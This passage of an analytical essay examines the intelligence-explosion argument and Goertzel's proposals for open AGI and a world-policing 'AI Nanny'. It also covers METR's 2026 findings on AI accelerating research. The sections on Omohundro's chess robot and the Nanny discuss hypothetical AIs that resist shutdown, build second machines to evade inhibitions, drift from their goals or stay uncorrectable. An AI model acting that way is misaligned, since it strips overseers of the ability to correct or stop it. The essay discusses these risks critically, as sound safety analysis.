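The intelligence explosion essay argues for a rise from human-level intelligence, written as 1H, to somewhere between 100H and 1,000H. At 1,000H, a machine with a high-school knowledge of physics could work out relativity within a day, and a thousand years of science might take one year. The essay does not commit to how quickly the rise would happen, but describes even a century-long climb as "an explosion of sorts".

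This makes the thesis easier to defend but much less informative. Loosemore and Goertzel say the first AGI might take five years to double its intelligence, or two months. Getting from 1H to 1,000H takes about ten doublings. If they all took as long as the first, the whole increase would take 50 years in the slow case and 20 months in the fast one. Loosemore and Goertzel call this a fairly minor difference in the underlying process, but it is the main thing to know for anyone trying to keep control of that process.

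### Slow experiments

Sandberg's third item is the most serious, because a self-improving machine has to find things out, and some experiments take time however clever the experimenter is. Loosemore and Goertzel's comparison is that nine pregnant women can't produce a baby in one month.

They reply that an AGI might find quicker experiments, perhaps learning from tiny samples what people now learn by waiting for a whole silicon crystal to grow. Their main argument is that if a shortage of scientists holds research back today, it would be an odd coincidence for experiments to have also reached their maximum speed. As evidence of the shortage, they point to companies' complaints that scientists are scarce and expensive, not that nature is too slow. More scientists would find faster methods, they argue, so experiments must still have room to speed up.

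This is a good argument that experiments can get faster, but the essay needs them to get faster by a factor of hundreds. The following example, which is not in the essay, shows why. Suppose a research project takes ten years, nine of thinking and one of waiting for experiments that nobody can shorten. A machine that thinks 1,000 times faster finishes the nine years of thinking in a little over three days. It still waits a year. The project as a whole goes only about 9.9 times faster:

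1 / (0.1 + 0.9/1,000) ≈ 9.9

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. Even infinitely fast thinking would not speed the project up more than tenfold. For a hundredfold speedup, the bottom of the essay's range, waiting could take up no more than about 0.9 per cent of the original time.

Loosemore and Goertzel partly concede the point. They claim that a thousand years of science could happen in one year, but add in brackets the condition that the speed of physical experiments does not become a significant factor, which is what Sandberg was asking about. Still, even a tenfold speed-up would put a decade of progress into each year, which is not reassuring.

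### Software, copies and clock speed

An AGI might also find its own software too complicated to improve. Loosemore and Goertzel expect it to be a better programmer than people, because it could connect directly to programming tools. If it still couldn't improve its software, it could build faster hardware instead. A thousandfold increase in clock speed, the rate at which a processor carries out its steps, would be enough for the intelligence explosion they describe.

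Loosemore and Goertzel return to clock speed whenever another route looks blocked, but it can't support that much of their argument. Faster hardware has to be developed, and they acknowledge that the AGI would need a hardware laboratory and experiments, some of them slow. Their answer to the objection about software therefore depends on their answer to the objection about experiments. They also argue that because signals in the brain pass about once a millisecond, a brain-like machine working at that pace could be sped up a great deal. But a machine that reached human level only by running modern chips at full speed would already be using that extra speed.

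The argument about copying is stronger. Each human expert starts from nothing as a baby, whereas one AGI that had become a world expert could be copied into a whole team by the next day. If the first AGI needed a supercomputer, people could perhaps build hundreds of these machines with a massive effort, but not a million within a couple of years. The authors think this would only slow the early stages. Today's AI systems support their point about copying itself, since a company can run a great many copies of a trained model at once. However, copies help only with work that can be divided into parts, and they don't shorten the year of waiting.

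The authors also expect governments to fund AGI heavily once it is in sight, as the United States did with Apollo. They argue that bandwidth between machines matters little if each works on its own problem, though they admit that limits inside a single machine might restrict its working memory. Light-speed delays should not matter until machines are far faster than brains. They add an objection not on Sandberg's list, that intelligence might require quantum computing, and answer that this would only cause a delay.

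Neither Sandberg's list nor the essay deals properly with diminishing returns. Loosemore and Goertzel say that positive feedback would "eventually lead to an explosion anyway", but this doesn't follow if each gain is smaller than the last. If the first AGI adds 1H to its successor, and each later gain is half the size of the one before, intelligence never gets past 3H. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad raises this kind of objection to the best-known philosophical defences of an intelligence explosion, arguing that they rest on implausible assumptions about growth.

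"Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable" warns early on against "promoting conclusions that seem too firm", because so many factors interact. It concludes, without justifying the change of tone, that the step from human-level AGI to an explosion "should not presently be a subject of serious doubt".

### Can a machine improve what it does not understand?

Loosemore and Goertzel's essay later became a book chapter, printed with a reply by the futurist Peter Bishop. He questioned its prerequisite for an intelligence explosion, an AGI that understands its own design. People do not understand their own design, he pointed out, and might build an AGI without ever doing so. The AGI might not understand its design either. If it were a neural network, a system that learns from examples and has no readable program, neither it nor its makers might be able to explain its judgments. Bishop expected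 machine intelligence to keep developing after the first AGI, but wrote "Who knows?" about whether that development would be explosive.

The essay again falls back on faster hardware, since a machine can run more quickly without understanding itself. Bishop thought this helped his side, because if speed alone produced intelligence, nobody would know how the intelligence worked.

Bishop was right about the kind of machine, since the leading AI systems are now neural networks whose makers understand only part of what goes on inside them. But the makers keep improving these systems by changing the data, the training method or the computing power, and an AI system can help with all of that without knowing how its own mind works. Bishop's objection therefore counts more against self-understanding as a prerequisite than against the intelligence explosion itself. Since self-understanding is less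 necessary than Loosemore and Goertzel thought, the explosion could begin earlier than they expected.

### AI research by AI in late 2026

There are signs that it has begun. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had staff at the AI company Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the results, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures. On well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR guessed that AI was responsible for around 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

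The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The assessment partly answers Sandberg's question, since it found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing return that would stop the pace from rising further. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the analysis of bottlenecks is among the redacted parts. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, the process Good described.)

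Doubling is also far short of 100H. As in the earlier example, a laboratory's pace doubles if AI makes half of the work take no time and leaves the other half unchanged. Any further speedup depends on that other half, where the evidence is less dramatic. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are quickly getting better at the skills AI research needs, and that these skills are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original tests showed the length of the tasks that leading models could complete doubling every four months, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. But when METR had models design new tests of AI systems, its staff judged none of them useful. The models were also worse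 than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sandberg's list does not include judgment about what is worth doing. The essay does not discuss it either, because its first AGI can by definition match the best human researchers.

Loosemore and Goertzel distinguished sharply between the build-up to the first real AGI and the explosion after it. In practice, systems with poor research judgment are already speeding up the work on their successors, so the explosion may have no clear start. Loosemore and Goertzel also thought it unlikely that any team could keep such a project secret. Anthropic has not hidden that its work exists, but outsiders see much less of it than the essay would lead one to expect.

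### What the essay concedes to the Institute

The Institute's warning depends on machines becoming far more capable than people, probably in a hard takeoff. In his October 2010 post, Goertzel said a hard takeoff was possible but that he could not estimate the odds with any confidence. He expected progress toward the level that could trigger one to be "somewhat gradual". A little over four months later, he and Loosemore treated the intelligence explosion itself as beyond serious doubt.

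The two statements are compatible because the gradual part comes before human-level AGI and the explosion comes after it. An explosion that takes 50 years is also not a hard takeoff. Goertzel had accepted the Institute's view of how far AI would advance, but not of how quickly. Likewise, in 2012 he and Muehlhauser listed among their points of agreement that AGI would transform the world after either a slow or a hard takeoff.

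But conceding that machines could reach 1,000H leaves Goertzel with more to explain. If they are going to get there at any speed, people will eventually live alongside something they cannot overrule, and the outcome will depend on its goals by then. A slow rise suits his plan of learning from early systems because it gives researchers decades to study those goals and correct mistakes, while a fast rise gives them months. He later proposed the AI Nanny partly to slow development.

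Loosemore and Goertzel also write that the fast case, a two-month doubling, is more likely if the first AGI consists of open-source software running on ordinary hardware. OpenCog was open source, and in the same month that he attacked the Scary Idea, Goertzel wrote that he could build a human-level thinking machine with the computers already available to him.

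## What Goertzel proposed: open development and a temporary AI Nanny

Goertzel's main plan was to build AGI soon, develop it in public and teach it to behave well. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), which he wrote with his OpenCog colleague Joel Pitt, gives a full account of the plan. Goertzel and Pitt offered no guarantees, because they doubted that anyone could be certain how a mind far beyond the human level would behave. They wanted to make a friendly AGI "significantly more likely than not".

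### Teaching machines in public

Much of the plan resembles progressive schooling. The AGI would learn ethics from teachers who followed their own rules, and it would learn to share before they taught it about justice in the abstract. The first OpenCog AIs taught this way were to be characters in a video game. Human players would teach them by talking to them, rewarding them and scolding them, and the characters would also watch how the players treated one another.

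The characters' top-level goals at the time included keeping up their energy, reducing uncertainty and seeking company. Goertzel and Pitt said they had not chosen these goals to promote friendliness, so the early experiments did not test the central idea.

Goertzel and Pitt wanted an AGI to have a few explicit top goals and work out smaller ones from them. They did not want to copy the way people handle goals, since people take up goals and drop them, and many abuse power once they have it. The AGI's goals would direct much of its activity, though OpenCog also allows for "spontaneous" activity that serves no stated goal. Goertzel and Pitt admitted that other processes in such a system might sometimes make it act against its explicit goals.

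The top goals would come from humanity at large. Goertzel and Pitt wanted online tools that would help people with opposed views talk at length until they reached a set of values in which everyone recognised enough of their own. They called the result Coherent Blended Volition. They modelled the process on one that had helped South Africans end apartheid peacefully, where opponents worked through possible futures together in detail. Nobody had done anything like it on a global scale, and the tools had to be ready before the first powerful AGI.

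Goertzel and Pitt also hoped that a community of AGIs with similar ethics could correct a member that went wrong. They conceded that this would fail if one member suddenly became far more intelligent than the rest while its ethics changed.

Goertzel and Pitt's last recommendation was to build advanced AGI sooner. Computers and programming tools keep improving, so the same ideas would take longer to develop in 2012 than in 2022, and slower development leaves more time to develop ethical theory alongside it. This plan works only if starting early does not speed up the whole field. But Goertzel wanted a "Sputnik of AI", and he and Pitt expected that after such a success countries would compete and no ban would hold, so an early success would also start the race early.

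### Who else gets the code

Goertzel and Pitt thought open development was probably safer than secret development, but called this an intuition and did not try to prove it. They distrusted elites who claim to know what is best for everyone, "even if they are genuine saints". Open code gets more scrutiny, and outside theorists can find specific flaws only in a design they can see. Secrecy may also fail, because a member of a secret project may defect, somebody may corrupt its leaders, or an outsider may take the work by force.

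Open development lets terrorists copy the code. Goertzel and Pitt replied that terrorist groups had made little use of the dangerous knowledge already public, because few of their members can turn new science into working systems. They added that nobody could estimate how much protection this lack of skill gives.

A shortage of clever terrorists probably gives less protection against AGI than against most technologies. Someone who reads about nuclear weapons still has to build one, whereas a copy of a finished AGI program already works and could supply the skills its new owners lack. Goertzel had himself argued a few months earlier that advancing technology lets people do more damage with less intelligence. If he was right, the shortage protects people only temporarily. Careless people can also use the code. Goertzel and Pitt imagined one team working cautiously while another rushed toward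 a Singularity with its own version of the same software.

The argument about elites is harder to dismiss, because a small group controlling a powerful AGI would be dangerous even if the AGI obeyed them perfectly. Goertzel has kept returning to this argument. He opened his 2015 review by noting that Bostrom would consider restricting advanced AI to a small set of government-approved researchers. On a later web page that again recommends "Nine Ways", Goertzel welcomed the newly founded OpenAI but pointed out that it had not committed to long-term openness. OpenAI later kept its most capable models closed.

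### The alternatives he rejected

The other proposal began from the danger that "Nine Ways" played down. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) asked readers to imagine a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young nerds joining terrorists who wanted to bring down civilisation. He thought this was already possible and expected such a group to become far more destructive within a couple of decades. He reviewed other futurists' proposed responses to such dangers and found none adequate.

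Kurzweil favoured "fine-grained relinquishment", giving up selected dangerous technologies and keeping the rest. Goertzel answered that regulators are too slow and unsophisticated to enforce it, and that enforcement will get harder as it becomes cheaper to cause destruction. Bill Joy, a computer scientist, and Bill McKibben, an environmental writer, wanted to give up much more, but Goertzel thought they had no practical way to do it. If the United States stopped work on AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, he wrote, China and Russia would see an opportunity and carry on.

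Yudkowsky wanted a vastly superhuman Friendly AI. Goertzel agreed that this would be ideal, but nobody had any idea how to build one. He expected human-level AI to need only moderate breakthroughs and ordinary engineering, so dangerous machines would probably arrive before a Friendly one.

De Garis thought that advanced AI would make humanity obsolete and that people should learn to accept it. He called those who put human survival above everything "Terrans". "Cosmists" see no reason to regret humanity's disappearance if its successors are more intelligent, more creative and perhaps more loving. A third group, the "Cyborgists", hope to avoid the choice by merging with machines, and Goertzel placed Kurzweil closest to them. De Garis considered this hope a delusion. He reckoned that a grain of sand could in principle compute far more than the whole human race does now, so the human part of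 any merged mind would soon be negligible.

Goertzel did not answer the grain-of-sand argument. He replied to the Cosmists that an accident might destroy all life and intelligence on Earth, leaving no worthy successor to humanity.

### A guardian for 200 years

"Gradually and reluctantly", Goertzel came to think that the best solution might be a machine that protects people from themselves while they work out how to create a good Singularity. The AI Nanny would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems across the world and control a huge number of robots, with connections to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automatic systems in people's homes. It would choose whatever actions it calculated would best serve its built-in goals:

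- not to change those goals, and not to change its own intelligence quickly
- to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years
- to help abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of useful things such as food, water, housing and computers
- to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to do its job
- not to do anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of it beforehand
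- to stay open-minded when thoughtful people suggest that it is misreading its goals.

Goertzel said he chose the nanny metaphor carefully, but a human nanny leaves when the children have grown up, while the second goal has the AI Nanny hand control to another machine. He assumed that by then people would know how to build a machine they could trust. If they did not, he suggested launching the Nanny again for another couple of centuries. To do that, people would have to make sure that the first Nanny did not hand control to an untrustworthy successor when its time ran out.

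Goertzel's argument for building a Nanny has five premises, and he regarded the first four as likely but uncertain. The first is that halting technology's advance is impractical. The second and third are that, as technology advances, individuals and small groups can do more harm with less intelligence and fewer resources, and people become less able to monitor it and prevent disasters. The fourth is that a Nanny is much easier to build than a technology that would very probably bring about a good Singularity. The fifth is a value judgment, that a permanent or very long ban on new technology would be undesirable. He concluded that trying to build a Nanny is "probably a good idea".

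The conclusion also requires the premise that the Nanny would be less dangerous than the technologies it polices. Goertzel discussed this premise only in his replies to objections, so much of the argument depends on those replies.

Goertzel did not enjoy proposing an AI Nanny. He described himself as a rebel who hates bosses and bureaucracies, and said he would not have written the essay at 22. By 44, he had come to think that human nature made a Nanny necessary, as it did government, though he found both offensive. He described the essay as a "call to brains" and asked readers for better ideas.

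After the 200 years, Goertzel wanted to make several copies of himself. Some would stay much as he was but never die, some would reach "godhood" by fusing with enormously powerful AI minds, and the rest would be somewhere in between. He wanted the same for his friends and family and anyone else who wished it, and anyone who preferred to remain a "legacy human" could do so. De Garis's three camps could all get what they wanted, provided the godlike copies left the legacy humans alone.

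### Is a Nanny easier to build?

Someone had told Goertzel that a Nanny would be harder to build than a self-improving Friendly AI. He found this "wholly implausible", and he was probably right about that comparison. A Friendly superintelligence has to keep its goals while repeatedly rewriting itself and becoming vastly more intelligent than its makers, whereas a Nanny avoids much of that difficulty by staying roughly as it is. Goertzel gave the same answer to Anissimov's doubts.

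Muehlhauser and Salamon objected more carefully in their paper on the intelligence explosion that building a safe Nanny might require solving all the problems of a full Friendly AI. The Nanny's list of goals gives this objection a good deal of support. To know what a strong majority would oppose, the Nanny has to predict how billions of people would judge plans they have never heard of. It also has to understand what people value about being alive if it is to abolish involuntary death without doing something monstrous. The Institute had been describing these problems of specifying human values, and limiting the Nanny's self-improvement does not remove them.

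Limiting the Nanny's intelligence does not help much either. Apes cannot supervise people, so by Goertzel's comparison people could not supervise the Nanny. He later made an argument for stable goals but could not extend it to barely human-level systems. That argument concerns machines that rewrite themselves, so it does not apply directly to a Nanny, but it suggests that a machine only modestly more intelligent than people is not necessarily the easy case.

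Goertzel's fourth premise holds in a weaker form, that a Nanny is easier to build, but perhaps not by much. He also needed it to be easier to build than a reckless AGI, since a careless team might otherwise finish first, but he and Pitt wrote that it was unclear which would be easier. A reader of the Nanny essay said more bluntly that while one group was working out how to build a Nanny, somebody else would be building an AGI.

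Goertzel split the problem into building a slightly superhuman AGI and turning it into a Nanny. He cited the AGI-09 survey on the first step and guessed that a serious effort could succeed in a couple of decades. He said the difficulty of the second step depended on the AGI's design. OpenCog and a few similar projects had explicit goals that programmers could write. He acknowledged that "nannification" might be a more serious problem in an AGI that closely imitated the brain and whose designers barely understood how it represented things. He suspected that the first advanced AGI would have explicit goals.

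The leading systems of 2026 are neural networks that their makers only partly understand, which makes them much closer to the kind he worried about. Developers can train such a system to follow written rules, but it contains no list of goals that they can read and check. Goertzel's own OmegaClaw relies partly on such a network, and it sometimes misunderstands its user. Such misunderstandings are a small fault in a software assistant but would be the central danger in a Nanny. Putting explicit goals in another part of the system would not remove that danger if the network had to interpret them.

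### Omohundro's chess robot

Goertzel knew readers would bring up Omohundro's paper on AI drives. He called it an "instant classic" but said its arguments were "mainly evolutionary", so they applied to an AI competing for survival against others of similar power, whereas a Nanny would have no such rivals.

This misdescribes the paper, which appeared in conference proceedings that Goertzel had helped to edit. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) derived the drives from the pursuit of goals. At the 2008 AGI conference in Memphis, he used the example of a robot that wants only to play good chess (*AGI-08 Talk*, 2009). The robot has a reason to resist being switched off, because it would then play no more chess. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), on Omohundro's website, adds that the robot would want money for chess books and tutors. The robot would have both motives even without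 a competitor.

In the talk, Omohundro said that competition pushes companies and species toward rational behaviour because rivals exploit their mistakes. He contrasted these with self-improving machines, which would look for every possible weakness in their own reasoning, including those that no rival was exploiting.

Goertzel could have given a better reply, which is that Omohundro defined drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", and several of the Nanny's goals are meant to counteract them. Omohundro doubted that this would work for self-improvement. If designers made a machine feel something like nausea when it thought of changing its own code, he said, it would treat the nausea as one more problem to solve whenever the change still served its goals. It might, for example, build a second machine to do the work.

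A well-written inhibition might avoid this by also covering second machines, so that the workaround would serve none of the Nanny's goals. But the Nanny's designers would have to anticipate every workaround, or describe what they meant well enough to rule out the ones they had not anticipated.

### Misread goals, and "Oops"

Goertzel argued that the Nanny would not make itself a dictator, because power corrupts people through human psychology and a machine built to pursue certain goals has no reason to replace them. Omohundro would largely agree, since he expected most systems to protect their goals. But the following year Goertzel argued that real systems may drift away from their stated goals. If he was right, a Nanny might also drift during its term of up to 200 years.

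If the Nanny's goals do stay fixed, so does any mistake in them. Goertzel called this "a tough problem, without a perfect solution" and pointed to the Nanny's goal of being open-minded about misreadings, but conceded that it might misread that goal too. The goal also covers only cases where the Nanny has misunderstood its instructions. If it has correctly understood bad instructions, there is no misreading to point out, and it has a strong inhibition against changing them.

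Goertzel also wanted people to "get a feel for its realities" before giving the Nanny too much power. That is sensible, but many of the ways the Nanny could go wrong would appear only once it was running the world's surveillance and robots. He answered only "Oops" when he imagined a critic asking what would happen if somebody noticed a fatal flaw shortly after the launch, when it was too late to undo the mistake.

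Goertzel's joke is honest, and he never claimed that the project was safe, only that it might be better than the alternatives. But his case against the Institute had relied on building early systems, learning from them and correcting mistakes. Building a Nanny that nobody can correct would mean abandoning that method when a mistake would do the most harm.

### Who would build it

Goertzel accepted that a Nanny would require a world government, "sort of". It would need either the most powerful governments to cooperate more closely than they do today or one party to install the Nanny without asking anyone else, and he thought both were conceivable.

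Goertzel's proposal that countries build a Nanny together undermines his case against Joy and McKibben. He had dismissed broad relinquishment because countries would not stop together, yet he expected them to cooperate on a Nanny once their leaders saw the dangers. Leaders that frightened might also agree to stop. Goertzel could reply that a ban fails if one country cheats, while a Nanny needs only one successful builder and can then enforce the rules itself. This is true, but it makes building a Nanny without anyone's permission look more practical than cooperating.

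It also makes the builders very powerful. Asked whether they might secretly program the Nanny to obey them, Goertzel said that other people who suspected this would probably capture and torture them for the password. That is a poor deterrent, because people could also suspect honest builders, who would have no password to give up, and dishonest ones would have the Nanny to protect them. His other suggestion, an open, international and democratic project, is much better because outsiders could look for hidden overrides. But open code would also help the hurried rival that he and Pitt had imagined, making it harder for the Nanny's builders to finish first.

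### Whether he kept the idea

Goertzel (2012) published an academic version of the proposal, *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. The philosopher David Chalmers had suggested that if no Singularity happens in the next few centuries, the most likely reason will be that people or human-level machines chose not to pursue it. Goertzel offered the Nanny as one plausible way for that to happen. The paper also allows for a Nanny designed to prevent the Singularity "eternally", an outcome that the fifth premise of the magazine essay counts as undesirable.

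"Nine Ways", published the same year, covers the Nanny in only a few paragraphs. Goertzel and Pitt saw no reason in principle why it could not succeed, but they asked how it could come to power ethically and what would happen if it behaved unpredictably. They then set it aside and returned to the idea of building AGI sooner.

His more recent statements fit that programme better than a Nanny. According to Chace, in *Never work with children or animals … or humans*, Goertzel thinks open-source movements like Linux should control superintelligence, rather than big technology companies or individual governments. When Shapira offered him the imaginary dial in 2026, he chose to speed up AI research.
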